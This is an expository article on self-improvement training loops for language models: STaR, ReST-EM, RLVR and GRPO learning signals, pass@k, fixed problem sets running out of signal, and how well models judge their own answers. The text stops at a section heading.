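# Recursive self-improvement loops in language models: how a model can train on its own output, and what limits the gains

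## What the loop is and what a capability ceiling means

A self-improvement loop trains a language model on its own output. The model produces answers, some check scores them, the better ones become training material, and the updated model repeats the cycle. The method has had its clearest successes in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Part of its appeal is that it relies less on human experts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) notes that expert annotation is expensive and raises the worry that people have little left to teach a model that has caught up with them.

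A capability ceiling is a level of performance that a model cannot pass through more rounds of the loop while the problems, the judge, the outside data and the model's size stay the same.

### The four steps

A language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Sampling means drawing from the distribution one token at a time, so the same prompt can yield a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens.

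Training changes the distribution. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of an existing model (the numbers inside it) so that a chosen set of example texts becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning needs no example texts. It uses a score, called the reward, for each of the model's own attempts and makes high-scoring attempts more probable. When the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the check as a function that returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training then aims to maximize the average reward over all the prompts.

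The loop puts these pieces in order:

```
model = base model
repeat:
    for each problem:
        generate:  sample several answers from the model
        evaluate:  score each answer with the verifier
        keep:      select the answers worth learning from
    improve:       train the model on what was kept
```

The base model is the model before the first round. The verifier is whatever determines if an answer is good, such as a program, a proof checker, a reference answer or another model.

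Suppose a model practises multiplication with a calculator as its verifier. It attempts 47 × 86 eight times and gets the right answer, 4,042, twice. The loop keeps those two attempts, including their written-out working, and fine-tunes the model on them, which makes similar working more probable. In the next round, perhaps four of the eight attempts are correct. Other problems may get easier too, since carrying a digit works the same way in 38 × 67. The model writes all the working itself, and the calculator only checks the answers. Reinforcement learning follows a similar loop, but it can also use the six failed attempts by making them less probable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces this kind of training to STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on those of its own explanations that end in a correct answer.

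### Counting what a model can reach

Average accuracy hides something the loop depends on, namely whether the model ever gets a given problem right. The usual measure of that is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^k, so for one problem

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k

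*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three programming problems that its model, Codex, solves in a single sample with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives about an 84% chance that at least one of ten attempts solves the second problem, and about a 39% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts solves the third (its pass@100).

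The score for a whole benchmark is the average of these per-problem values, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out. Averaging p across problems first would give a different result. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had the same 28.8% chance of being solved per sample, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them. So p must be very small for the remaining 30% or so, and a loop that samples eight answers at a time will rarely solve those problems.

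The exact value of p is unknown, and putting the measured success rate into the formula in its place gives an answer that is too low on average, because the formula is concave in p. The Codex team therefore drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 - C(n - c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the 200 are all wrong.

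### Origins

The idea of a machine that improves itself is decades older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Working loops came from board games, where a program can practice by playing itself and the rules determine the winner. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was an early example, and in the 1990s IBM's TD-Gammon came close to the best human backgammon players after 1.5 million games of self-play. The best-known precedent is AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). It started from random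 play, given only the rules. A search guided by the current neural network chose the moves for both sides, and the result of the game supplied the score. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predicted results closer to the actual ones, and the updated network then played the next games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours. But each game needed its own network, and one trained on chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, points out.

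### Four sources of a ceiling

**Human demonstrations.** Experiments with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, tested this ceiling directly. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did but played worse, and the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The limit comes from the "improve" step. Training makes a model more like its examples, so a model that learned to copy human games perfectly would play like a human.

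Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the argument to language models. Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. Their broader claim, that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important fields, is a forecast. The Go experiment is much clearer evidence, but the rules of Go determine exactly who won, and most of those fields have no comparable test of success.

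**A fixed set of problems.** Problems enter the loop at the "generate" step, but a fixed set can fail at the "keep" step, when all the answers to a problem score the same and there is nothing to choose between. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes how GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to one problem, scores each 0 or 1, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. Answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less so. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. For a group of G independent answers, each with probability p of being right, the chance of this is p^G + (1 - p)^G. With eight answers, that is under 1% when p is 0.5, and about 92% when p is 0.99 or 0.01.

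Such wasted groups are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found no signal in 69% of 800 groups of four answers, logged while a nine-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the hard end the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% with sixteen attempts each. At the easy end, the loop runs out of useful problems as the model improves. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 problems, and the share of groups without signal rose toward 100% as the model came to solve the problems every time. The simulation treats each problem as a separate skill, so practice on one cannot help with another, and the pace in a real model could be quite different. The share also rose in a logged training run that the paper analyses.

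*Gradient Starvation* proposes dropping the subtraction and always scoring a right answer +1 and a wrong one -1, so that even a group of failures updates the model. That helps when p is small. It helps very little when p is practically zero, because the average push toward success is proportional to how much a small change in the parameters would raise p, which is also practically zero. AlphaZero mostly avoided this problem for a reason specific to games. It played against itself, so its opponent started as a beginner too and improved exactly as fast as it did.

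The "evaluate" step sets a ceiling because training raises the verifier's score, and correctness improves only to the extent that the two agree. If the verifier is a calculator that rounds to eight digits, it marks the exact answer to a longer product wrong and the rounded one right, so further training makes the model better at rounding. Silver and Sutton raise the same concern about human raters, who usually judge an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters undervalue.

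In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu rank judges by how far they can be trusted: formal proof checkers first, then running code against tests (which a wrong program can pass), then models trained or prompted to judge, and last a model's own confidence in its answer. Across the literature, they find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the judge is more trustworthy. They call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law, which seems right, because tasks with a proof checker differ from tasks without one in many other ways.

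**What the base model can produce.** This limit also applies to the "generate" step. The later steps can only choose among sampled answers, and if p is one in a billion, the first success takes about a billion attempts on average. A language model gives almost any text a probability above zero, so in principle it can produce almost any answer. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, so they look at what a model reaches within budgets such as 128 or 1,024 attempts. To check for lucky guesses, they examined 25 very hard grade-school questions that the base model had answered correctly, and found at least one attempt with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

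On this measure, they found that RLVR made solutions already within the base model's reach more frequent but added no new ones, a result that started a long dispute. In principle, the limit can move, because each round changes the distribution. Practice on solvable problems might raise the chance of solving a related one from p = 0.000001 to p = 0.001, which is high enough for sampling to find a solution.

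### Three things called self-improvement

The term "self-improvement" covers activities with little in common. Chen, Wang and Qu collected 1,250 papers, nearly three quarters of them posted in 2026, on models that self-refine, self-reward, self-play or self-evolve. The papers often don't specify what improves.

In one sense of self-improvement, a model improves only its answer. It drafts, criticises the draft and rewrites it without any training, so its parameters stay the same and it is no more capable when it starts the next question. Without outside information, even the answer may not get much better. The survey describes an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round was enough to make it rise again.

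Training on self-made data is different, because the gain stays in the parameters. This is the sense that fits the four-step loop. Yang and colleagues define it by two properties: the process runs without continuing human annotation, and each round builds on the results of earlier ones. Their definition allows outside verifiers and even teacher models, so the calculator loop qualifies. A closed loop is a much stricter thing, in which every training signal comes from the model being trained, with no calculator and no answer key. (Chen, Wang and Qu use the same phrase for a loop that no human reviews, which is a different condition.)

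Another category is automated AI research, in which a system proposes and tests changes to the methods people use to build models. It accounts for 139 of the survey's papers, compared with 340 on training models with data they generate themselves.

### When a loop is recursive

Good's argument was about a machine that gets better at designing machines, which the calculator loop does not produce. After ten rounds the model multiplies better, but the calculator, the rule for keeping answers and the training procedure have not changed. If anything, later rounds achieve less, because more and more problems give no signal. A loop is recursive in the strict sense only if the improved system is also better at making further improvements. That could happen if the model judges its own answers or sets its own problems and gets better at it, or if it rewrites the training code.

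Recursion in this sense still doesn't guarantee unlimited growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrows the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics (unrelated to the k in pass@k), which is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces. Enrico Fermi's first reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. For a self-improving system, k is roughly how much further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible. Suppose a first gain of g leads to a second of kg, a third of k²g and so on. If k is below 1, the total never exceeds g/(1 - k). With k = 0.5, a first gain of 10 points leads to a total of at most 20 points, however many rounds follow.

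One argument Yudkowsky sets out for a low k is that most searches for improvements get exponentially harder as the easy ones run out, so returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. His argument for a high k is that an AI, unlike a human civilisation, can put its gains straight back into faster hardware and better algorithms for its own thinking.

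## Training on the model's own successful attempts

In the simplest loop that works, a better model solves more problems, which gives it more of its own solutions to train on in the next round. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues built such a loop in *STaR* (2022) using GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They had large sets of questions with answers but almost no worked reasoning, and they wanted the model to supply the reasoning. Each round follows the four steps of the loop, with the answer key as the verifier, and the rounds repeat until accuracy stops rising. Before each question, the prompt shows the model about ten worked examples.

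STaR fine-tunes the original GPT-J in every round, rather than the model from the previous round, to avoid overfitting (learning the training examples so closely that performance on other problems suffers). So only the data improves from round to round. STaR took one attempt per question, while later versions sample several, which makes it more likely that a hard question yields an attempt worth keeping.

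GPT-J started with under 1% accuracy on two-digit addition. The loop improved its accuracy in stages, and the model stayed poor at sums of a given length until it was good at sums one digit shorter.

STaR added a technique called rationalization for questions that the model always gets wrong. The prompt includes the correct answer as a hint, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads to it. If it succeeds, the loop removes the hint and trains the model on the result as if it had worked out the answer unaided. With rationalization, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, and the model learned to add numbers of several lengths at once.

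On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, the loop without hints raised accuracy from 36.6% to 68.8%. Adding hints raised it to 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is thirty times larger. On grade-school word problems, hints made little difference (10.7% with them, 10.1% without), perhaps because knowing the final answer doesn't help much in working out the steps.

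### Sampling and fine-tuning as expectation-maximisation

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, showed that this kind of loop is a case of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the missing part is the solution. The loop has the problem x and a check r(x, y), equal to 1 if solution y is right and 0 if not, but nobody has supplied y. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y, its chance of solving the problem is

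p(x) = Σ r(x, y) π(y|x), summed over all possible solutions y.

The method, ReST-EM, tries to raise log p(x) by alternating two steps:

- **E-step.** Hold the model fixed and form a target distribution q(y|x) = r(x, y) π(y|x) / p(x). This is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the rest scaled up to total 1.
- **M-step.** Hold q fixed and choose new parameters that maximise the average of log π(y|x) over solutions drawn from q.

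In practice, the E-step samples solutions and discards the wrong ones, and the M-step is ordinary fine-tuning on the rest. An inequality justifies alternating the two. For any q that puts all its weight on correct solutions, log p(x) is at least -KL(q‖π), where KL measures how far π is from q. The E-step picks the q that makes the two sides equal. The M-step then moves π closer to q, which raises the right-hand side, so the average of log p(x) over the problems cannot fall. This guarantee assumes exact steps and covers only the training problems. It also requires p(x) to be above zero, since otherwise the E-step cannot form q.

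The experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models, which made 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. A problem with p = 0.9 yields about 29 correct solutions, while a problem with p = 0.05 yields one or two, so the easy problems would dominate the training data. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes the same bias in any scheme that gives every problem the same number of attempts. ReST-EM limits this bias by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

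Repeating the cycle helped. The larger model scored 41.9% on test problems after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. But test accuracy rose little after the first round, while accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round. On a smaller set of 2,342 programming problems, test accuracy fell in the second round, probably from overfitting. Singh and colleagues also found that training on one model-written solution per problem worked better than training on one human-written solution for the same problems. They suspect that the model learns more easily from its own solutions because they are closer to what it already writes.

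An older method, expert iteration, alternates in the same way. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed it for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A slow "expert" picks moves by searching through possible continuations, and a fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate it. The network then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. In their tests, the trained network roughly matched the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games. With that network guiding it, the search beat the original version in 97% of games, whereas doubling the original search's effort would have given a win rate of only 56%.

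Anthony and colleagues point out that the apprentice can gain no more in a round than the expert's lead over it. In a language-model loop, the expert is the model plus the verifier. If some attempts at a problem succeed, the filtered output is always right, so the expert's lead is 1 - p, where p is the model's success rate on a single attempt. If every attempt fails, there is no lead. Tree search can find strong moves that the network would rarely have chosen, while repeated sampling is much worse at finding solutions the model rarely produces.

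### Reinforcement learning as a graded filter

Filtering gives each attempt a weight of 1 or 0. Reinforcement learning uses a wider range of weights. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write several popular algorithms as the same update:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of w ∇log π(y|x)

The term ∇log π(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make attempt y more probable, and w is the attempt's weight. If w is 1 for correct attempts and 0 for incorrect ones, the update is fine-tuning on the correct attempts. GRPO gives positive weights to above-average attempts and negative weights to below-average ones. Reinforcement learning also samples new attempts after every one or two small updates, while ReST-EM builds a whole dataset before training.

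Training a model only on its correct attempts can improve it almost as much as GRPO, which also learns from incorrect ones. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) started with a seven-billion-parameter model that averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks. GRPO raised the average to 56.3%, and training only on correct attempts raised it to 56.1%. The correct-only method improved the model faster at first, but the model's answers quickly became less varied, and GRPO eventually did better.

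The same experiments included a simpler algorithm that scores every right attempt +1 and every wrong one -1, without subtracting the average, and it reached 53.9%. Most of GRPO's advantage over it came from ignoring problems on which all the attempts had failed, because training on those did harm. This counts against the proposal in *Gradient Starvation* to make use of all-wrong groups by scoring them -1. Making four bad answers less likely doesn't identify which of the many other possible answers should become more likely.

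### How much a problem can teach

Take one problem that the model solves with probability p. A right attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average score is p. After subtracting that average, a right attempt has weight 1 - p and a wrong one has weight -p. Write g₊ for the average of ∇log π(y|x) over right attempts and g₋ for its average over wrong attempts. Right attempts turn up with probability p and wrong ones with probability 1 - p, so the average update is

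p × (1 - p) × g₊ + (1 - p) × (-p) × g₋ = p(1 - p)(g₊ - g₋)

The bracketed term is a vector that points away from the wrong attempts and toward the right ones. Its length differs between problems, so p(1 - p) doesn't fully determine how much the model learns. But p(1 - p) multiplies the whole vector, and it is zero when p is 0 or 1. *LearnAlign* (2025) interprets p as how often the model sees a success and 1 - p as how much room it has left to improve.

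Subtracting the average score from each attempt's score reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average. When the model already solves a problem every time, each attempt's score equals the average, so each update is exactly zero. Without the subtraction, training would still raise the probability of every sampled attempt, and these updates would cancel out only over many samples.

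Under other weightings, the signal is still zero when the model's success rate p on a problem is 0 or 1, but its size in between changes. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, √(p(1 - p)), so its signal is proportional to √(p(1 - p)) rather than p(1 - p). Another method keeps only the right attempts and gives each problem the same total weight, however many right attempts it yields. With eight attempts per problem, the signal is then proportional to (1 - p) times the chance that at least one attempt is right.

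| p | Weight of a right attempt | Weight of a wrong attempt | Signal, p(1 - p) | Signal under GRPO | Signal from right attempts only, equal weight per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never occurs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.9 | -0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | -0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | -0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | never occurs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two weight columns are for the plain version with the average subtracted. The signal columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. With GRPO, the model learns 60% as much from a problem it solves 10% of the time as from one it solves 50% of the time, compared with 36% for the plain version. The weighting in the last column favours hard problems. All three signals are zero for problems the model always or never solves, so changing the weighting cannot make it learn from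 them.

Davis and Recht reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They show that the plain version maximizes p itself, GRPO maximizes roughly arcsin √p, and the right-only version maximizes roughly log p. All three objectives increase with p, so all are highest at p = 1. They see no reason to prefer the more elaborate objectives to p, and they note that no choice of weights helps if neither the model nor its engineers can produce a right answer.

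### Why a fixed problem set runs out

As the model masters the easy problems in a fixed set, fewer are left for it to learn from. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open reinforcement-learning system, also reports this trend. Other problems are too hard to produce any successful attempts to train on. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model made 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems and failed every attempt on 147 of them. Training on other problems can sometimes make such problems solvable, as it did for longer sums in STaR, but most of the 147 remained unsolved throughout training.

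Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show this plateau after a very long training run in *RLVE*. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had already gone through more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic and science. Another 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average over six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points. From the same starting point, 1,100 hours on newly generated problems that got harder as the model improved raised the average by 3.37 points. The model could therefore still learn, but it had little left to learn from the old problems.

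The new problems were also of different kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. To isolate it, the same team ran a smaller experiment in which they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a single task, such as sorting lists of numbers. When they capped the difficulty at a low level, the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts eventually fell to zero, and learning stopped.

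A model may still learn from problems it has mastered, however. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, by Kim and colleagues, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 128 attempts at each. The model solved 2,455 problems every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times. Ordinary RLVR on the full set raised its average score on five benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.9%. The team then took one of the rare wrong attempts at each of the 2,147 problems, cut it off partway, and trained the model to continue from there to the right answer. They chose the cut so that the model would recover about half the time, which puts p near 0.5 without new problems. The average rose to 44.5%, slightly more than the 44.0% from training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems.

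That gain flattened out too. Another 600 training steps brought no improvement, and fresh wrong attempts from the improved model added only half a point. Training on the 2,898 problems that the model had not mastered reached just 41.7%, which is harder to reconcile with the table because those should have been the useful problems. The team guesses that many of them became easy soon after training began. If so, a problem's initial p is a poor guide to how long it will stay useful.

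DAPO discards problems on which the model's attempts are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This keeps those problems from diluting the updates, but *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it abandons the hard ones. *Reinforce-Ada* gives hard problems more attempts instead. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, going from 8 attempts to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to 47%. When successes are much rarer than that, new problems are the more direct remedy, and a later section covers them.

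### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The loop counts an attempt as successful if its final answer is right, but it trains on the whole attempt, including the reasoning. On a five-option question, guessing is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that the reasoning in many kept attempts did not justify the answer. In one common pattern, the model wrote that the answer must have some property and that its choice had it, without further justification.

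Filtering still helps on average. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 70 use unsound reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. The filter keeps 27 sound attempts and 14 unsound ones, so the share of sound attempts rises from 30% to 66%. If the question has only two possible answers, unsound attempts succeed half the time, and the share rises only to 44%.

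*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a general version of this result for GRPO. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with probability β, and a share s of attempts is sound, the average weight of a sound attempt is proportional to (1 - s)(α - β). So training favours sound reasoning when α is larger than β. STaR offers modest evidence that this happens in practice. Twenty crowdworkers compared explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

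The theorem is about averages, though. Training gives a lucky attempt the same weight as a sound one with the same answer. A shortcut that works on every training problem has a β as high as α, so training does not discourage it.

Some ways of getting more right answers also produce more faulty reasoning. Sampling at a higher temperature gave STaR more correct answers by luck, and on addition the written working degenerated into nonsense. Giving the model the correct answer as a hint can lead it to write steps that only appear to reach that answer. Singh and colleagues dropped these hints after early tests because they produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning.

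The usual response is to add a process reward, which scores each step of an attempt as well as the answer. A solution with a false step loses credit at that step even if its answer is right, and a failed solution gets some credit for a good beginning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a team trained an agent to answer questions by searching, and rewarded only the final answer. Performance climbed, flattened at around training step 2,000, and stayed below that of a smaller published agent. The team blames the plateau partly on the reward, which gave the agent no guidance on when to search again or how to fix a weak query.

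Scoring individual steps can also restore some of the missing signal, because attempts with the same final mark may differ in their steps. *SEVA* (2026) uses a process reward to train a model that checks whether sources support a claim. It found that with a right-or-wrong reward, the spread of scores in a group shrank to about 0.05 after 350 updates, leaving practically no gradient.

Checking each step requires a verifier that can tell good steps from bad ones. For reasoning in ordinary language, the verifier is usually another model, and its mistakes become part of the training signal. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that moderate random verifier errors mostly just slowed training, while systematic errors could stall it or make it collapse.

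## How well a model can judge its own answers

When there is no answer key and no program can check the result, the most convenient verifier is the model itself. But a model that grades its own work may accept the mistakes it tends to make. The loop's gains then depend on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability with one number. Their definition uses the following symbols:

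- f is the model that generates answers, and f(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to problem x.
- u(x, y) is the true quality of the answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- J(f) is the average of u over all problems and all the answers f gives to them. With scores of 1 and 0, it is the model's accuracy.
- û(x, y) is the score that a judge gives the answer. The judge can be f itself.
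- w turns the score into a weight. A simple filter gives weight 1 to answers above a threshold and 0 to the rest.
- f[w(û)] is the reweighted model, which gives answer y with probability proportional to f(y|x) × w(û(x, y)).

The generation-verification gap is then

gap = J(f[w(û)]) - J(f)

The generation-verification gap is the accuracy gained by reweighting a model's answers according to its own scores for them. With a simple filter, the gap is the accuracy of the answers the judge keeps minus the accuracy of all the answers. The reweighting is the same as the E-step of ReST-EM, except that it uses the judge's score instead of the answer key.

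Song and colleagues use a babysitting problem to illustrate the gap between a model's accuracy before and after it filters its own answers. A babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, so the right answer is $10. Three of the model's five answers are right. When the model judges them, it accepts two of the right answers and a wrong one that adds an invented $2 bonus. Filtering therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points.

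For a single problem and a judge that only accepts or rejects, the gap has a simple formula. If a share p of the answers is right, and the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then

gap = p(1 - p)(a - b) / (pa + (1 - p)b)

In the example, a is 2/3 and b is 1/2. The gap is positive whenever a is larger than b, so even a judge that accepts many wrong answers helps if it accepts right answers at a higher rate.

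A model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, so the plain gap is a poor way to compare strong and weak models. The relative gap divides each problem's gap by the room left for improvement, then averages the results. For the babysitting problem, the relative gap is 6.7/40, or about 17%.

If training copied the reweighted distribution exactly, a round would raise accuracy by the size of the gap. Real training can raise it by less, or by more for reasons unrelated to judging. For example, some of the first-round gains in Song and colleagues' experiments came from models learning the required answer format.

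### Measurements on older models

Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem in two test sets, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), and then judged each answer once. The team tried several ways of judging, such as reading the probability of the word "Correct", asking for written reasoning followed by a score, and comparing answers in a knockout tournament.

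For the smallest models, Llama-2 7B and the two Qwen models with half a billion parameters, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every method, although these models did solve some of the problems. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 51 competition problems that the model had failed 1,024 times each, and found no sign that it was better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it.

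Among larger models, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), but only with certain judging methods, such as reasoning before scoring. The plain gap showed no such trend.

Pairing different models as generator and judge separated the effects of the two roles, and showed that better models make mistakes that are harder to detect. On GSM8K, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 judge raised the accuracy of the half-billion-parameter model's answers by 21.6 points, but raised the accuracy of its own answers by only 2.3 points. When the small model judged the large model's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

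The gap also fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeated the cycle with Qwen-1.5 models. The rate was similar in models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The team suggests that the models settled on wrong answers to some questions, which would also explain why their answers became less varied.

All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the versions used had only been pretrained. The exact numbers are therefore a poor guide to current models, which have had extensive training in reasoning.

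### Why checking is sometimes easier than solving

Solving a Sudoku can take many false starts, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Computer scientists call a problem NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most of them believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it, and this open question is known as P versus NP.

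For many other tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing one. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet that takes seconds to propose takes years to test. Preparing an answer key in advance makes a competition problem trivial to check, and preparing a good set of tests does much the same for a program, but a closed loop has neither.

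Even when checking is easy in principle, a model may do it badly. In Song and colleagues' tests on 4 × 4 Sudokus, only the largest models gained from judging their own solutions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its solutions by its own judgments added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing from filtering. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* objects more generally to the argument from complexity theory that checking should be easier than solving. It argues that to the extent that a model retrieves familiar text instead of computing, the amount of computation that checking needs is irrelevant.

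Answers to factual questions give a model little to check. A wrong sum may contain a visible mistake, but the name of a wrong capital city does not. On trivia, Song and colleagues found gaps below one point for every model in the Qwen-2 family, including one that answered 41% of the questions correctly. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) also found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in tests of knowledge, across nine tasks.

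Models can recognise some facts that they cannot recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models, which consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. The gap between recognition and recall usually disappeared with more training on the same facts. They found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4, which gave the right score for about half of a sample of basketball games from around 2013. But when asked to check a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time.

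The two results may differ because the experimenters made the altered scores, while a model judging itself has to reject wrong answers that it has just produced and so already considers likely.

### Newer models and the Self-Verification Cliff

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with a measure close to the generation-verification gap: the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the model's ordinary accuracy. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something from judging their own answers, while the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing, possibly because they already check their work as they write. Phrases like "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of the older models' answers. A small gap can therefore mean that the model has already used its judgement while writing the answer.

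Training in reasoning made the Qwen models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers, even though it made them better at judging answers from other model families. Across pairs of models, the judge accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the ones it was judging.

In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models from 2026 and found that a plain self-check did not raise the GSM8K accuracy of any of them. It lowered the accuracy of one four-billion-parameter model by 15.5 points.

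Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, measured how much of a model's ability is lost when it has to choose among its own answers. The test used 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, with eight attempts at each. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a right one on only 41.9%. Jain calculates that its choices recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. The model's judgement therefore added about 7 percentage points, which a loop could use, but missed another 13. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible improvement. Choosing the most common answer did not eliminate the loss either.

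Jain concludes that the loss grows with ability, because the stronger model lost more points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the conclusion fits Song and colleagues' finding that a better model's errors are harder to detect.

A stronger judge from another model family raised the share of right choices by 3.5 points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. Chance could explain both differences, since they amount to only three and two problems out of 86. The Qwen-2 pairings are better evidence that an outside judge helps if it is good enough for the model it is judging, and can do harm if it isn't.

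A model that is strong in general can still be a poor judge, though. Kim also used Gemini 3 Flash Preview as an outside judge, and it accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model. Both models come from Google, so shared mistakes are one possible cause. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) got better results from agreement among different models. On problems from the 2024 AIME, choosing the answer that a panel of other models supported captured all of the available improvement. A single model acting as judge captured practically none on any of the five test sets.

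### A judge with a blind spot

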